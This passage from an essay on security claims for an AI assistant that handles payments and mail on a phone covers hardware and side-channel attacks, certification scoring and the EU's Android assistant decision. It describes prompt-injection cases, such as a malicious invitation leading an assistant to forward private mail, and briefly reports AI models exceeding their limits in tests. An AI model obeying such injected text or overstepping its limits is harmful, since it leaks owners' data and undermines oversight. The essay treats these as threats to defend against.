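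The circuit itself costs almost nothing, but getting into a position to add it is expensive, which probably limits the attack to insiders and governments. Such positions exist because most chip companies send their designs to outside factories. When Becker and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no reported hardware trojan in practice, so both studies are evidence that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often they happen.

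Inspection is a poor safeguard for an individual owner because looking for changes means removing the chip's layers and photographing them, which destroys the chip. A factory's customer can do this to a sample, but an owner cannot do it to a phone they want to keep using. Dopant changes are especially hard to see. Yang and colleagues note that finding them requires removing all the layers and imaging them comprehensively with an electron microscope, although ordinary testing is more likely to expose them because they cannot easily be made to depend on a complicated trigger.

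### Opened chips

*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes invasive attacks as costly and slow, but more precise than attacks that leave the package alone.

In July 2026, Ledger's security team disclosed an attack on the Tangem card, a cryptocurrency wallet shaped like a bank card. The researchers fired a laser pulse at the chip to reset the card's password to one they chose, which gave them control of the wallet. The Hacker News reports that the attack requires the physical card and a laboratory costing about $250,000, and that cutting the card open leaves obvious damage. Tangem cannot fix cards already sold because they do not accept software updates.

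At that price, few thieves would attack the payment phone for money, because the bank accepts at most 1,000 euros a day from it and an owner who notices the phone is missing can have the bank cancel its key. But the laboratory can be reused. If it is used on 100 phones, the equipment costs 2,500 dollars per phone, plus skilled labour. An intelligence service would probably consider that cheap for access to a diplomat's mail.

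### Attacks that leave the package closed

Fault injection disturbs a chip at a critical moment to cause an error, such as skipping a security check. Some methods work through the intact package. *Keyless Entry* (2025), which targets a protected area of flash storage, uses electromagnetic pulses instead of lasers because lasers would require thinning the package.

Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) applies the same kind of attack to the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a processor used in many Android phones. The attacker must have the phone, open its case and use suitable electronic equipment, for which Ledger publishes open-source designs. The researchers gained complete control of the processor. They spent about three months developing the attack, but repeating it takes between 100 seconds and 17 minutes on average, since each attempt takes about a second and between 0.1% and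 1% of attempts succeed.

MediaTek replied that such attacks were out of scope because it had designed the chip for consumer products, not for uses such as finance. A company that puts a payment agent on one of these phones is therefore relying on the chip for a purpose its maker excludes. Ledger has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells hardware wallets, but MediaTek's reply supports it.

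Ledger's team later got into a powered-off Nothing CMF Phone 1 with a laptop and a USB cable. SecurityBrief UK reports that the attack took 45 seconds, recovered the phone's PIN and decrypted its storage. The attack exploited a flaw in the startup software of some MediaTek processors, so it required no pulse equipment.

#### Memory-bus interception

Cloud providers sell "confidential computing", in which the processor encrypts a customer's memory so that even the provider should be unable to read it. In 2025, three studies broke this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the server. KU Leuven announced the Battering RAM attack, developed with the University of Birmingham. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed a second attack, WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues,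 2026), by members of the WireTap team, extends that work to newer DDR5 memory. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported a fourth attack, DDRop.

| Attack | Reported cost | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under 50 euros | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Under 1,000 dollars | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under 1,000 dollars | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory |
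| DDRop (2026) | Under 200 dollars for the interposer | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP |

Earlier research had put the cost of memory interception equipment at around 170,000 dollars. A threat model that excluded memory interception because only wealthy laboratories could afford it would have overestimated the cost by a factor of at least 170.

TEE.fail also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. This would stop most outsiders, but not a dishonest cloud provider, which already controls the server's software.

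The interposer has to be on the machine under attack, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), but the attack can also undermine trust in other machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a server that Intel's checks reported as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a false report that any computer was running protected software. They got a web interface for a language model to pass NVIDIA's confidential-computing check while it ran without protection. An owner whose assistant uses a "confidential" cloud model could therefore be sending private mail to an unprotected machine, even if no interposer had ever been attached to it.

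Intel and AMD replied that these attacks were outside the scope of their products' protection. Intel (2025) said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. An integrity feature on newer Xeon processors does give additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel left the scope unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. The Hacker News (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

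Intel advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected before trusting it. Some services now verify that a server is in a known, secure data centre. That check makes sense for a cloud server, but a phone has no secure location.

These findings do not carry over directly to phones. All four attacks target server processors with removable memory modules, while a phone's memory is normally soldered in place. The encryption can also differ. Intel's older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel dropped some of that version's safeguards on servers to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. It has since discontinued the older version. A phone's memory may still be vulnerable, and somebody would have to test the phone to find out.

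A physical attack on one consumer device can also help compromise others if their chips share a secret. In March 2026, a researcher said he had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from a consumer Intel platform used in some Pentium and Celeron processors. Intel (2026) explains that this key decrypts a second key specific to each device. An attacker would presumably still need the encrypted key from each victim, but would not have to repeat the hardest step, extracting the shared key. Intel says the researcher had physical access to outdated, improperly configured systems.

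### Attacks that need only a program

Some side channels require instruments near the device, but programs can measure many others, including timing, from the inside.

Spectre attacks are the best-known example. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. A wrong prediction leaves traces, which another program can use to infer data it has no permission to read. In August 2026, researchers at MIT disclosed Interrupt Injection, which bypasses some of the defences against Spectre. The Hacker News reports that on a Linux computer with an AMD Zen 2 processor and all the default defences on, an ordinary program read the kernel's memory at about 5.5 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, it found and read the file of scrambled passwords. Reading a 32-byte key at that speed would take about six seconds, although the errors would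 probably force the attacker to read it several times. Linux now includes a fix.

Another Spectre attack, disclosed in September 2026, affects the engines that web browsers use to run code, on processors from several makers. Browsers routinely run code from the pages they open, so the attacker's program may not have to be an installed app or plug-in.

Side channels can quickly become faster, though designers sometimes dismiss them as too slow to matter. In August 2026, researchers leaked a login token from one program to another on Cloudflare's cloud service at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the rate of an attack from 2021. At that speed, a 256-bit secret would leak in 21 seconds, compared with about two hours at the 2021 rate. The researchers controlled both programs, and Cloudflare has since improved its defences.

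Memory-disturbance attacks alter data instead of reading it. In Rowhammer, a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program or the kernel. *GPUHammer* (2025) cites tests in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) notes that Rowhammer can flip bits in page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use. Memory makers have added countermeasures, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

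Two Rowhammer attacks from 2026 let an ordinary program take control of a whole computer through its graphics card. GPUBreach also needed bugs in NVIDIA's driver. GPUThor worked on four workstation cards even with error correction turned on, the defence NVIDIA recommends. Neither result applies directly to phones, which use different graphics hardware and memory.

These attacks take skill to develop but no special equipment to carry out. Once a program works on one phone model, its author can send it in a single update to every phone of that model that has a particular plug-in.

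### The case for excluding altered and opened chips

No program on the payment phone can reliably check the chip it runs on, just as a mediator's self-check cannot reveal that an attacker has replaced the mediator. Adding malicious silicon to the adversary class would therefore make the 50-euro promise false, and the agent's designers could not fix that by changing the mediator or the plug-ins.

The effective defences are in supply chains and the physical design of chips, so the makers of an AI agent can't implement them themselves. A chip company can vet its factories, inspect samples and keep untrusted components apart. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes a version of this for processors assembled from several small chips. A trusted factory uses older, cheaper technology to make the base layer that connects the chips, and monitors in that layer check what the untrusted chips send to one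 another. An untrusted chip could still produce wrong results internally, but it would have more trouble stealing keys from the rest of the processor.

The same argument mostly applies to invasive attacks, since resistance to them depends on how the chip is built. Agent designers can still limit the consequences by relying on checks that run on other chips. The bank enforces its daily limit on different chips, and a separate approval device would also have its own. If that device used a chip from another supplier, an attacker with access to one factory would need access to a second to forge the owner's approval.

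### Lost and stolen phones

Other people often get physical access to a phone because its owner leaves it in a taxi, a thief steals it, or a partner picks it up at home. Ledger argues that no threat model for a device so easily lost can reasonably exclude hardware attacks, and Android's threat model already includes attackers with physical access.

This argument doesn't affect malicious silicon, because stealing a phone doesn't let the thief tamper with how its chip was made. But it does mean that designers can't exclude invasive attacks on the grounds that physical access is rare. They have to rely on the cost of the laboratory and the skill required. That is reasonable if the agent can only make payments up to a set limit, but weak if it can read a diplomat's mail.

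The case against excluding physical attacks is much stronger for attacks that leave the package closed. A designer who excludes all physical attacks on a phone like the Nothing CMF Phone 1 has excluded a thief who needs only a laptop, a cable and 45 seconds. If the phone cannot withstand such a thief, the designer should say so and plan for the loss. Suppose a thief extracts the bank credentials and the approval key, and the owner reports the theft 48 hours later. Those 48 hours can fall on three calendar days, so the bank's daily limit would cap the loss at 3,000 euros. The bank can cancel the key after the report, but nobody can recall any mail the thief has already taken.

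### What "side channels excluded" can hide

AgentKernel excludes side channels, but its adversary class includes someone who writes a malicious plug-in. That person can choose what code the plug-in runs, including a Spectre attack. The adversary class seems to cover everything the plug-in's code might do, but the exclusion removes some of the most dangerous possibilities.

On the payment phone, the calendar plug-in might run in a sandbox that gives it access to the calendar and a network connection. If its code can read the mediator's memory through a side channel, it can send the bank credentials to its author, who can then make payments without the mediator. The 50-euro limit fails even though the plug-in never exceeded its permissions and the kernel worked as intended. The designers could say that the theft was out of scope, but the owner, who had read that the phone withstands malicious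 plug-ins, would have good reason to feel misled.

The wording also leaves the status of Rowhammer unclear. Rowhammer corrupts memory instead of leaking information, so it is arguably not a side channel. If a plug-in used it to take over the kernel, the designers and a tester could disagree about whether the attack had refuted the claim.

How much a defence's guarantee is weakened by excluding side channels depends on what the attacker can run. Side-channel attacks require a carefully timed program. An attacker who can only place text in an email usually cannot run one if the assistant reading it can call only a few fixed tools, so the exclusion weakens the guarantee against that attacker only slightly. If the assistant can write and run its own code, the same email may be enough to start such a program.

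Designers have reason to be cautious, because they cannot redesign the processor and a promise to withstand every side channel would be hard to believe when researchers had disclosed two new Spectre attacks within two months. Processor makers also leave part of the work to programmers. In response to a study of side channels on servers, AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends writing code whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Cryptographic software can follow that advice, but doing so is much harder for an assistant that searches a mailbox for a name.

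### A more precise exclusion

An exclusion is clearer if it describes the attacker's access instead of naming a technique, because the same technique can work with different kinds of access. *CHERI under Fault Injection* notes that attackers can inject some faults remotely, though less precisely. *Thunderhammer* (2025) causes Rowhammer errors through a laptop's Thunderbolt port, so the attacker must connect to the machine but doesn't have to open it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone, although a designer might have assumed that only a physical attack could reach it.

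The designers of the payment phone should therefore state where the attacker's code may run, what the attacker may connect or open, which hardware and updates the claim assumes, and what the owner could lose in each excluded case. For example:

> The 50-euro limit covers programs that a plug-in runs in its sandbox. On the listed phone models with the November 2026 update, this includes programs that use the side-channel and memory-disturbance attacks on the attached list. The limit does not cover unlisted side-channel or memory-disturbance attacks, or anyone who connects equipment to the phone, opens its case or a chip, or altered a chip before the phone was sold. Any of these attackers may be able to read the owner's mail and make payments up to the bank's limit of 1,000 euros a day.

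A tester can refute this claim by using a listed attack to break the 50-euro limit from inside the sandbox. The owner can also see from the statement that a stolen phone puts the mail at risk.

The statement is still weak against new attacks, like a filter that blocks only known prompt injections. The designers can improve it by running the plug-in's code on a different computer from the mediator, so that the two share no processor or memory through which the plug-in could steal the bank credentials. Having the bank keep the daily total and moving approvals to a separate device would limit the loss from stolen credentials to at most 50 euros a day, whichever side channel the thief used.

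## Certifying a claim and keeping it current

A tester can try to refute a claim that specifies which phone models and updates it covers and which attacks it excludes. Few owners can run such tests, and a bank has little reason to accept the phone maker's own results. A certificate lets both rely on an independent evaluator. Evaluators rarely have more than a few months, so a certification scheme has to specify how much attacker effort a product should withstand.

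### Scoring an attacker's effort

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The maker writes a security target, which sets out the threats the product should counter and the assumptions behind its defences. A laboratory then looks for ways to attack the product. Under the standard's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators consider ways to bypass a defence, tamper with it, guess its secrets, monitor it for leaks or exploit poor instructions.

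Several weaknesses of the payment phone would fit this list, such as the delay between a check and the action it approves, which could let the assistant make two 20-euro payments at once. Evaluators also count instructions as unreasonable if following them is "unduly onerous". That might apply if the phone relied on its owner to study a hundred approval prompts a day.

Evaluators score the effort an attack takes on five factors and add the points. The table below applies the long-standing general Common Criteria scale to two attacks on the payment phone. In the first, the author of the calendar plug-in writes a program that reads the bank credentials from the mediator's memory through a side channel. In the second, a thief opens the phone's secure chip and uses a laser to get at the approval key. The scores are illustrative, and another evaluator might choose different categories.

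| Factor | Range of points | Hostile plug-in | Invasive chip attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to two months: 7 | Up to three months: 10 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | Public: 0 | Restricted documents: 3 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
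| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built types) | Standard: 0 | Custom-built: 7 |
| Total | | 13 | 32 |

The plug-in's author gets no points for access because they can buy the same phone and practise on it for as long as they like.

An attack that scores 9 or less requires only a "basic" attacker, one that scores 10 to 13 an "enhanced-basic" attacker, 14 to 19 a "moderate" one and 20 to 24 a "high" one. A score above 24 is beyond high. If the chip attack were the easiest way into the phone, the phone would be rated as resistant to attackers with high potential. But the plug-in attack scores 13, so an enhanced-basic attacker can carry it out. The phone therefore withstands only basic attackers, and a stronger chip would not improve its rating.

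The threshold sets the effort limit that the adversary class C needs. A tester can refute a rating by demonstrating an attack that falls within the security target and scores below the threshold. The rating still depends partly on judgement. If evaluators thought the plug-in attack would take slightly more than two months, its time score would rise to 10 and its total to 16, and the unchanged phone would move up a level.

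### Attacks that are cheap to repeat

The general scale gives one score to the whole attack. EU evaluators of smartcards and similar chips instead score the work of developing an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another device, and then add the two. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that people who rely on certificates need to know both costs. It gives these points for time:

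| Time taken | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Over a month | 5 | 8 |

Ledger's attack on the MediaTek phone processor took about three months to develop but takes no more than 17 minutes on average to repeat. It would get 5 points for time on this scale, while an attack that took several days each to develop and to repeat would get 6, even though it would first succeed much sooner. Products score better if they make every attack slow, including repeats, which is sensible for a phone that sells in the millions.

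Evaluators assume that the first attacker gives the next one complete instructions, though ENISA acknowledges that rival criminals might not share that much. If the first attack reveals a master key common to all the devices, repeating it adds no points to the attack's difficulty rating.

Mao (2025), of the test laboratory Applus+, gives a complete example of scoring an attack on a related class of hardware. The device checks the signature on new firmware, but an attacker can infer from its error messages that a well-timed disturbance could make it skip the check. The attacker briefly disturbs the supply voltage and loads forged firmware. Developing the attack scores 14 and repeating it scores 14, for a total of 28, which is rated "moderate resistance".

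Whether an attack is useful also depends on what happens outside the chip. If a bank cancels a stolen card's keys within days, an attack that takes a week to extract them is impractical, but a year-long attack can be worthwhile if the card contains keys for a whole system. On the payment phone, prompt cancellation could make a slow attack on the approval key useless.

The draft European standard described in iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) covers secure chips that should resist attackers with moderate or high attack potential. A certificate at that level supports the assumption that the approval key is safe in the chip, but it covers the kernel, the mediator or the assistant only if the security target includes them.

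Software is harder to score. A working group at GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, listed what an evaluation method would have to handle, including huge amounts of code, long lists of known flaws, and flaws that evaluators cannot show to be exploitable. Prompt injection adds another difficulty, because an attack that works once in 1,000 emails scores close to zero for effort if a program can send all 1,000 in an hour.

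### The European decision on Android

Google will soon have to help decide which AI assistants are safe enough for a phone. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes duties on the largest digital platforms. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* groups the features into ways to start an assistant, sources of context, ways to act on the phone, and computing resources.

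Google may set eligibility conditions for five of them:

| Feature | What it gives an assistant |
|---|---|
| Centralised access to app data | Data that apps have stored on the phone and agreed to share |
| Context-aware intelligence | The ability to make suggestions based on the screen, location and other context |
| Structured on-device integration | Functions that other apps offer, such as sending a message |
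| Screen automation | The ability to operate apps in a separate virtual window |
| System integration | Control of settings such as Bluetooth |

Google must publish draft terms for certifying assistants by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when applications open. An assessment may take no more than four weeks. Most of the measures must be in place by 1 August 2027, but Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

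The Commission has published 32 pages of measures, but it had not yet published its full reasoning when Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) analysed them on 22 July. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on 28 September to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert.

#### The Commission's case

About 60% of European mobile users have Android devices. The European Commission argues that rivals cannot compete with Gemini unless they get equally deep access to Android. An assistant that cannot read the calendar or act in other apps will lose to one that can, however good its model is. Bruegel (2026), an economics think tank, adds that people generally carry only one phone, so a rival has no other way to reach them.

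The Commission also points to several protections. Users decide which assistants get access, EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies, and Google may take strictly necessary and proportionate steps to protect the integrity of its system.

#### Google's objections

*Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) sets out the objections that Google's Android security chiefs made in August. They warn that the decision gives any app continuous, hidden access to the microphone, camera and screen without certification. The European Commission says apps get access under the same conditions of user consent and awareness that apply to Google. If Google enforces those conditions, the access should not be hidden. But a user who agrees to let an assistant listen still cannot tell whether it will keep the recordings safe.

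Google also objects that users can bypass certification, even for screen automation, and I find this persuasive. On the payment phone, a scammer could call the owner, pose as the bank and talk them into installing an uncertified "security assistant". If that assistant could operate the bank's app, it could take up to 1,000 euros a day without going through the mediator. Certification would stop it only if the owner had left the requirement switched on. The bank's app therefore needs its own way to refuse automation, and that refusal should hold even if the user skips certification.

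Kleidermacher and Liderman object that outside certifiers could approve assistants without oversight by Google or phone makers, and they want Google to keep the power to approve, suspend and revoke. Twelve security experts signed their call for closer consultation. At least three of them work for companies that test or certify products, so they have both relevant experience and a commercial interest in certification.

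#### Who controls certification

Critics on the other side think Google has kept too much control. According to Wolters Kluwer, the measures let Alphabet approve the outside certifiers, revoke certificates and appoint the body that hears appeals. Alphabet can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of harmful practices. These powers are hard to reconcile with Google's complaint about a lack of oversight, although Google may mean that it has no say in individual approvals.

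The five features open to conditions are also the ones a rival assistant needs most, because they let it perceive what is happening on the phone and act on it. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper, the DMA's term for such a platform, could not decide at its own discretion which companies benefit. Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction and suggests that the Commission probably considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. Most of Google's compliance reports will become public only if the Commission asks for public versions, so rivals will have less chance to spot unfair treatment.

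This criticism is strongest when the conditions are vague. A company that both writes the test and decides who passes can then reject a competitor without showing which condition the competitor failed.

### Making "adequately hardened" checkable

One condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The condition does not specify an attacker, so no attack can clearly show that an assistant fails it. If an assistant forwards private mail after reading a malicious invitation, its maker can reply that the hardening was adequate and the attack exceptional. Google could also reject an assistant that had passed every test by saying that some key risk remained.

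A more useful condition for an assistant that reads mail and operates apps might be:

> The attacker can send the user emails and calendar invitations and has practised on their own copy of the assistant, but cannot run code on the user's phone. On the listed version of Android, this attacker cannot make the assistant send mail or calendar text to a recipient the user has not approved, operate an app the user has not allowed, or use a permission the user has revoked.

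Android can enforce the limits on apps and permissions itself, so the system should fail certification after a single successful attack. The certifier should determine whether the fault is in Android or in the assistant, because a rival's assistant should not lose its certificate over a bug in Google's code.

If keeping mail away from strangers depends on the model's judgement, the terms should state an acceptable failure rate and the number of scenarios and attempts, and should require testers to develop new attacks against the assistant under test.

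Four weeks is short for such work. ENISA expects laboratory testing of a new chip at the highest level to take about three person-months. A team of three could fit that into four weeks, but would have little time left to investigate a surprising result. More realistically, the maker would commission most of the testing before it applies, and the certifier would repeat a sample of the tests and try some attacks of its own.

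The condition above also leaves out a dishonest provider that keeps a copy of each email its assistant reads. To cover this, the certifier would need a separate claim about what data reaches the provider and how long the provider keeps it. Network tests could check what data reaches the provider, but checking how long it is kept would depend on audits of the provider's computers.

#### Testing both sides' claims

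Bologa (2026) argues in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* that regulators should test security objections rather than dismiss them because the objector has a commercial interest. The results could support Google or count against it. She suggests asking an assistant to rearrange a meeting, then testing how it handles a malicious invitation, a data transfer to an unapproved service and a revoked calendar permission. Google's own assistant should face the same tests where it has comparable abilities.

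This would help settle much of the dispute. If rival assistants failed much more often than Gemini under the same conditions, Google would have evidence for strict certification. If Gemini failed as often, the problem would lie in giving any assistant this much authority, and excluding rivals would not solve it. Bologa also wants independent experts to test whether scammers can exploit the option to skip certification. They would need to test more than the software, because the attack works by manipulating the owner.

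In tests during 2026, some AI models went beyond the limits set for them. Bologa considers this a reason to check that assistants stay within their assigned tasks even when nobody is attacking them.

### How a true claim goes out of date

A certificate reports what evaluators concluded about a particular version of a product on a particular date. The two chip certificates in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* are each valid for five years. A phone that gets monthly updates would receive about 60 in that time, so a claim about the whole phone would soon describe software the phone no longer ran, even if the chip stayed the same.

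#### Attacks get cheaper

A claim can also expire while the product stays the same. Suppose the author of the plug-in attack publishes the program. Another attacker now needs only a day rather than two months, and some competence rather than expertise, so the attack's score on the general scale falls from 13 points to 3. The unchanged phone no longer withstands even basic attackers.

AI models can have the same effect without any publication. If a model did most of the expert's work, a proficient attacker might develop the plug-in attack within a week, and the attack would then score 4 points. Designers who based their claim on the scarcity of experts would have to revise it as soon as such a model became available, even if nobody had used it against their phone.

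The rules for chips account for part of this. The time and skill that went into inventing a new kind of attack count towards its score only until a date that the certification authorities choose. After that date, ENISA gives no points for the invention, so the same attack on the same chip scores lower.

Attack equipment also gets cheaper, as it did for intercepting a server's memory, and lists of known attacks become outdated just as quickly. A claim of side-channel resistance that covered every Spectre attack known in July 2026 would have been out of date by the end of August.

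#### Cryptography can fail on a different schedule

The bank trusts a signed approval on the assumption that nobody can forge the signature. Common Criteria evaluators check that a product implements its cryptography correctly, but their vulnerability analysis excludes weaknesses in the algorithm itself. A phone could therefore keep a good score while mathematicians made its signatures easier to forge, so somebody has to watch for such advances separately.

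The consequences of a broken algorithm depend on what it protects. If attackers learn to forge the phone's approvals, the bank can stop accepting them and ask for a different kind of signature. Encrypted mail is harder to protect, because an eavesdropper may have recorded it years earlier and can decrypt it once the method exists. The hardest case is the public key in a phone's Boot ROM, which the maker cannot replace. If attackers could forge signatures that match it, they could get the phone to accept their own startup software. Designers should leave the widest safety margin in the parts they cannot repair later.

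#### Authority grows

An assistant can also gain powers that its certificate doesn't cover. Whenever Google adds functions to one of the 11 features for its own services, it must offer them to rivals at the same time. The European Commission included this rule to stop Google from gradually restoring its advantage. As a result, an assistant certified in May 2027 could have more power over the phone by December, without any change to its own code. The terms should therefore tie each certificate to a list of functions and require new tests before an assistant uses a dangerous addition. Google would have to meet the same requirement for Gemini, since otherwise every round of testing would give it a head start.

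The provider may also replace the model without updating the app, since many assistants use models that run on their providers' servers. A record of the app's version would not show this change, and the measured success rates of prompt injection would no longer apply.

### What should trigger a new evaluation

Repeating every test after every change would be slow and expensive, and a maker might delay urgent repairs to avoid it. Designers can reduce the work by recording which assumptions each promise depends on, so that when an assumption changes, they know which promises to test again.

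| Event | What it puts in doubt | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An update changes the kernel or the mediator | The trusted code works as specified | Retest the affected checks and the separation between programs |
| The owner adds a plug-in, or an update adds functions | The combined permissions are safe | Have the phone repeat its permissions check before granting access |
| The provider replaces the model | The measured failure rates still apply | Repeat the prompt-injection tests with new attacks |
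| Someone publishes an attack or a cheaper tool | Attacks on the phone take enough effort | Score the attack again and compare it with the threshold |
| A signing key leaks, or its algorithm weakens | Nobody can forge signatures | Replace the key or algorithm and review everything that relied on it |
| A real theft uses an excluded attack | The adversary class matches real attackers | Reconsider what the claim should cover |

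The payment phone shows why this record is useful. If the assistant's provider replaces its model, the designers have to retest a promise that the assistant will pay the right invoice, but not the 50-euro cap, because the mediator is designed on the assumption that the model may propose anything. An urgent kernel repair should go out at once, before the retest, since leaving a known flaw open to preserve a certificate would defeat the certificate's purpose.

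Some changes can go unnoticed, because an attacker may keep a new flaw secret and a provider may not announce a new model. Certificates therefore need an expiry date as well as triggers, and providers should have to report model changes. A chip's certificate can last five years, but a year seems a reasonable upper limit for an assistant's, because attacks, models and features are all changing within months.

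The certifier also needs a way to act before the new evaluation is finished. According to Wolters Kluwer's account of the measures, Google can suspend an assistant that has been engaging in harmful practices. That power may not cover an assistant that has done nothing harmful but in which researchers have just found a serious weakness. The certification terms could cover this case by letting the certifier withdraw one dangerous function, such as screen automation, while the assistant keeps the rest. They should require written reasons and a quick appeal, because the certifier could use the same power to keep a competitor off the phone.

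If researchers publish an attack on the phone's approval key, the bank can lower its daily limit while evaluators investigate, without waiting for Google. It could do the same for phones with boot flaws that can't be repaired.
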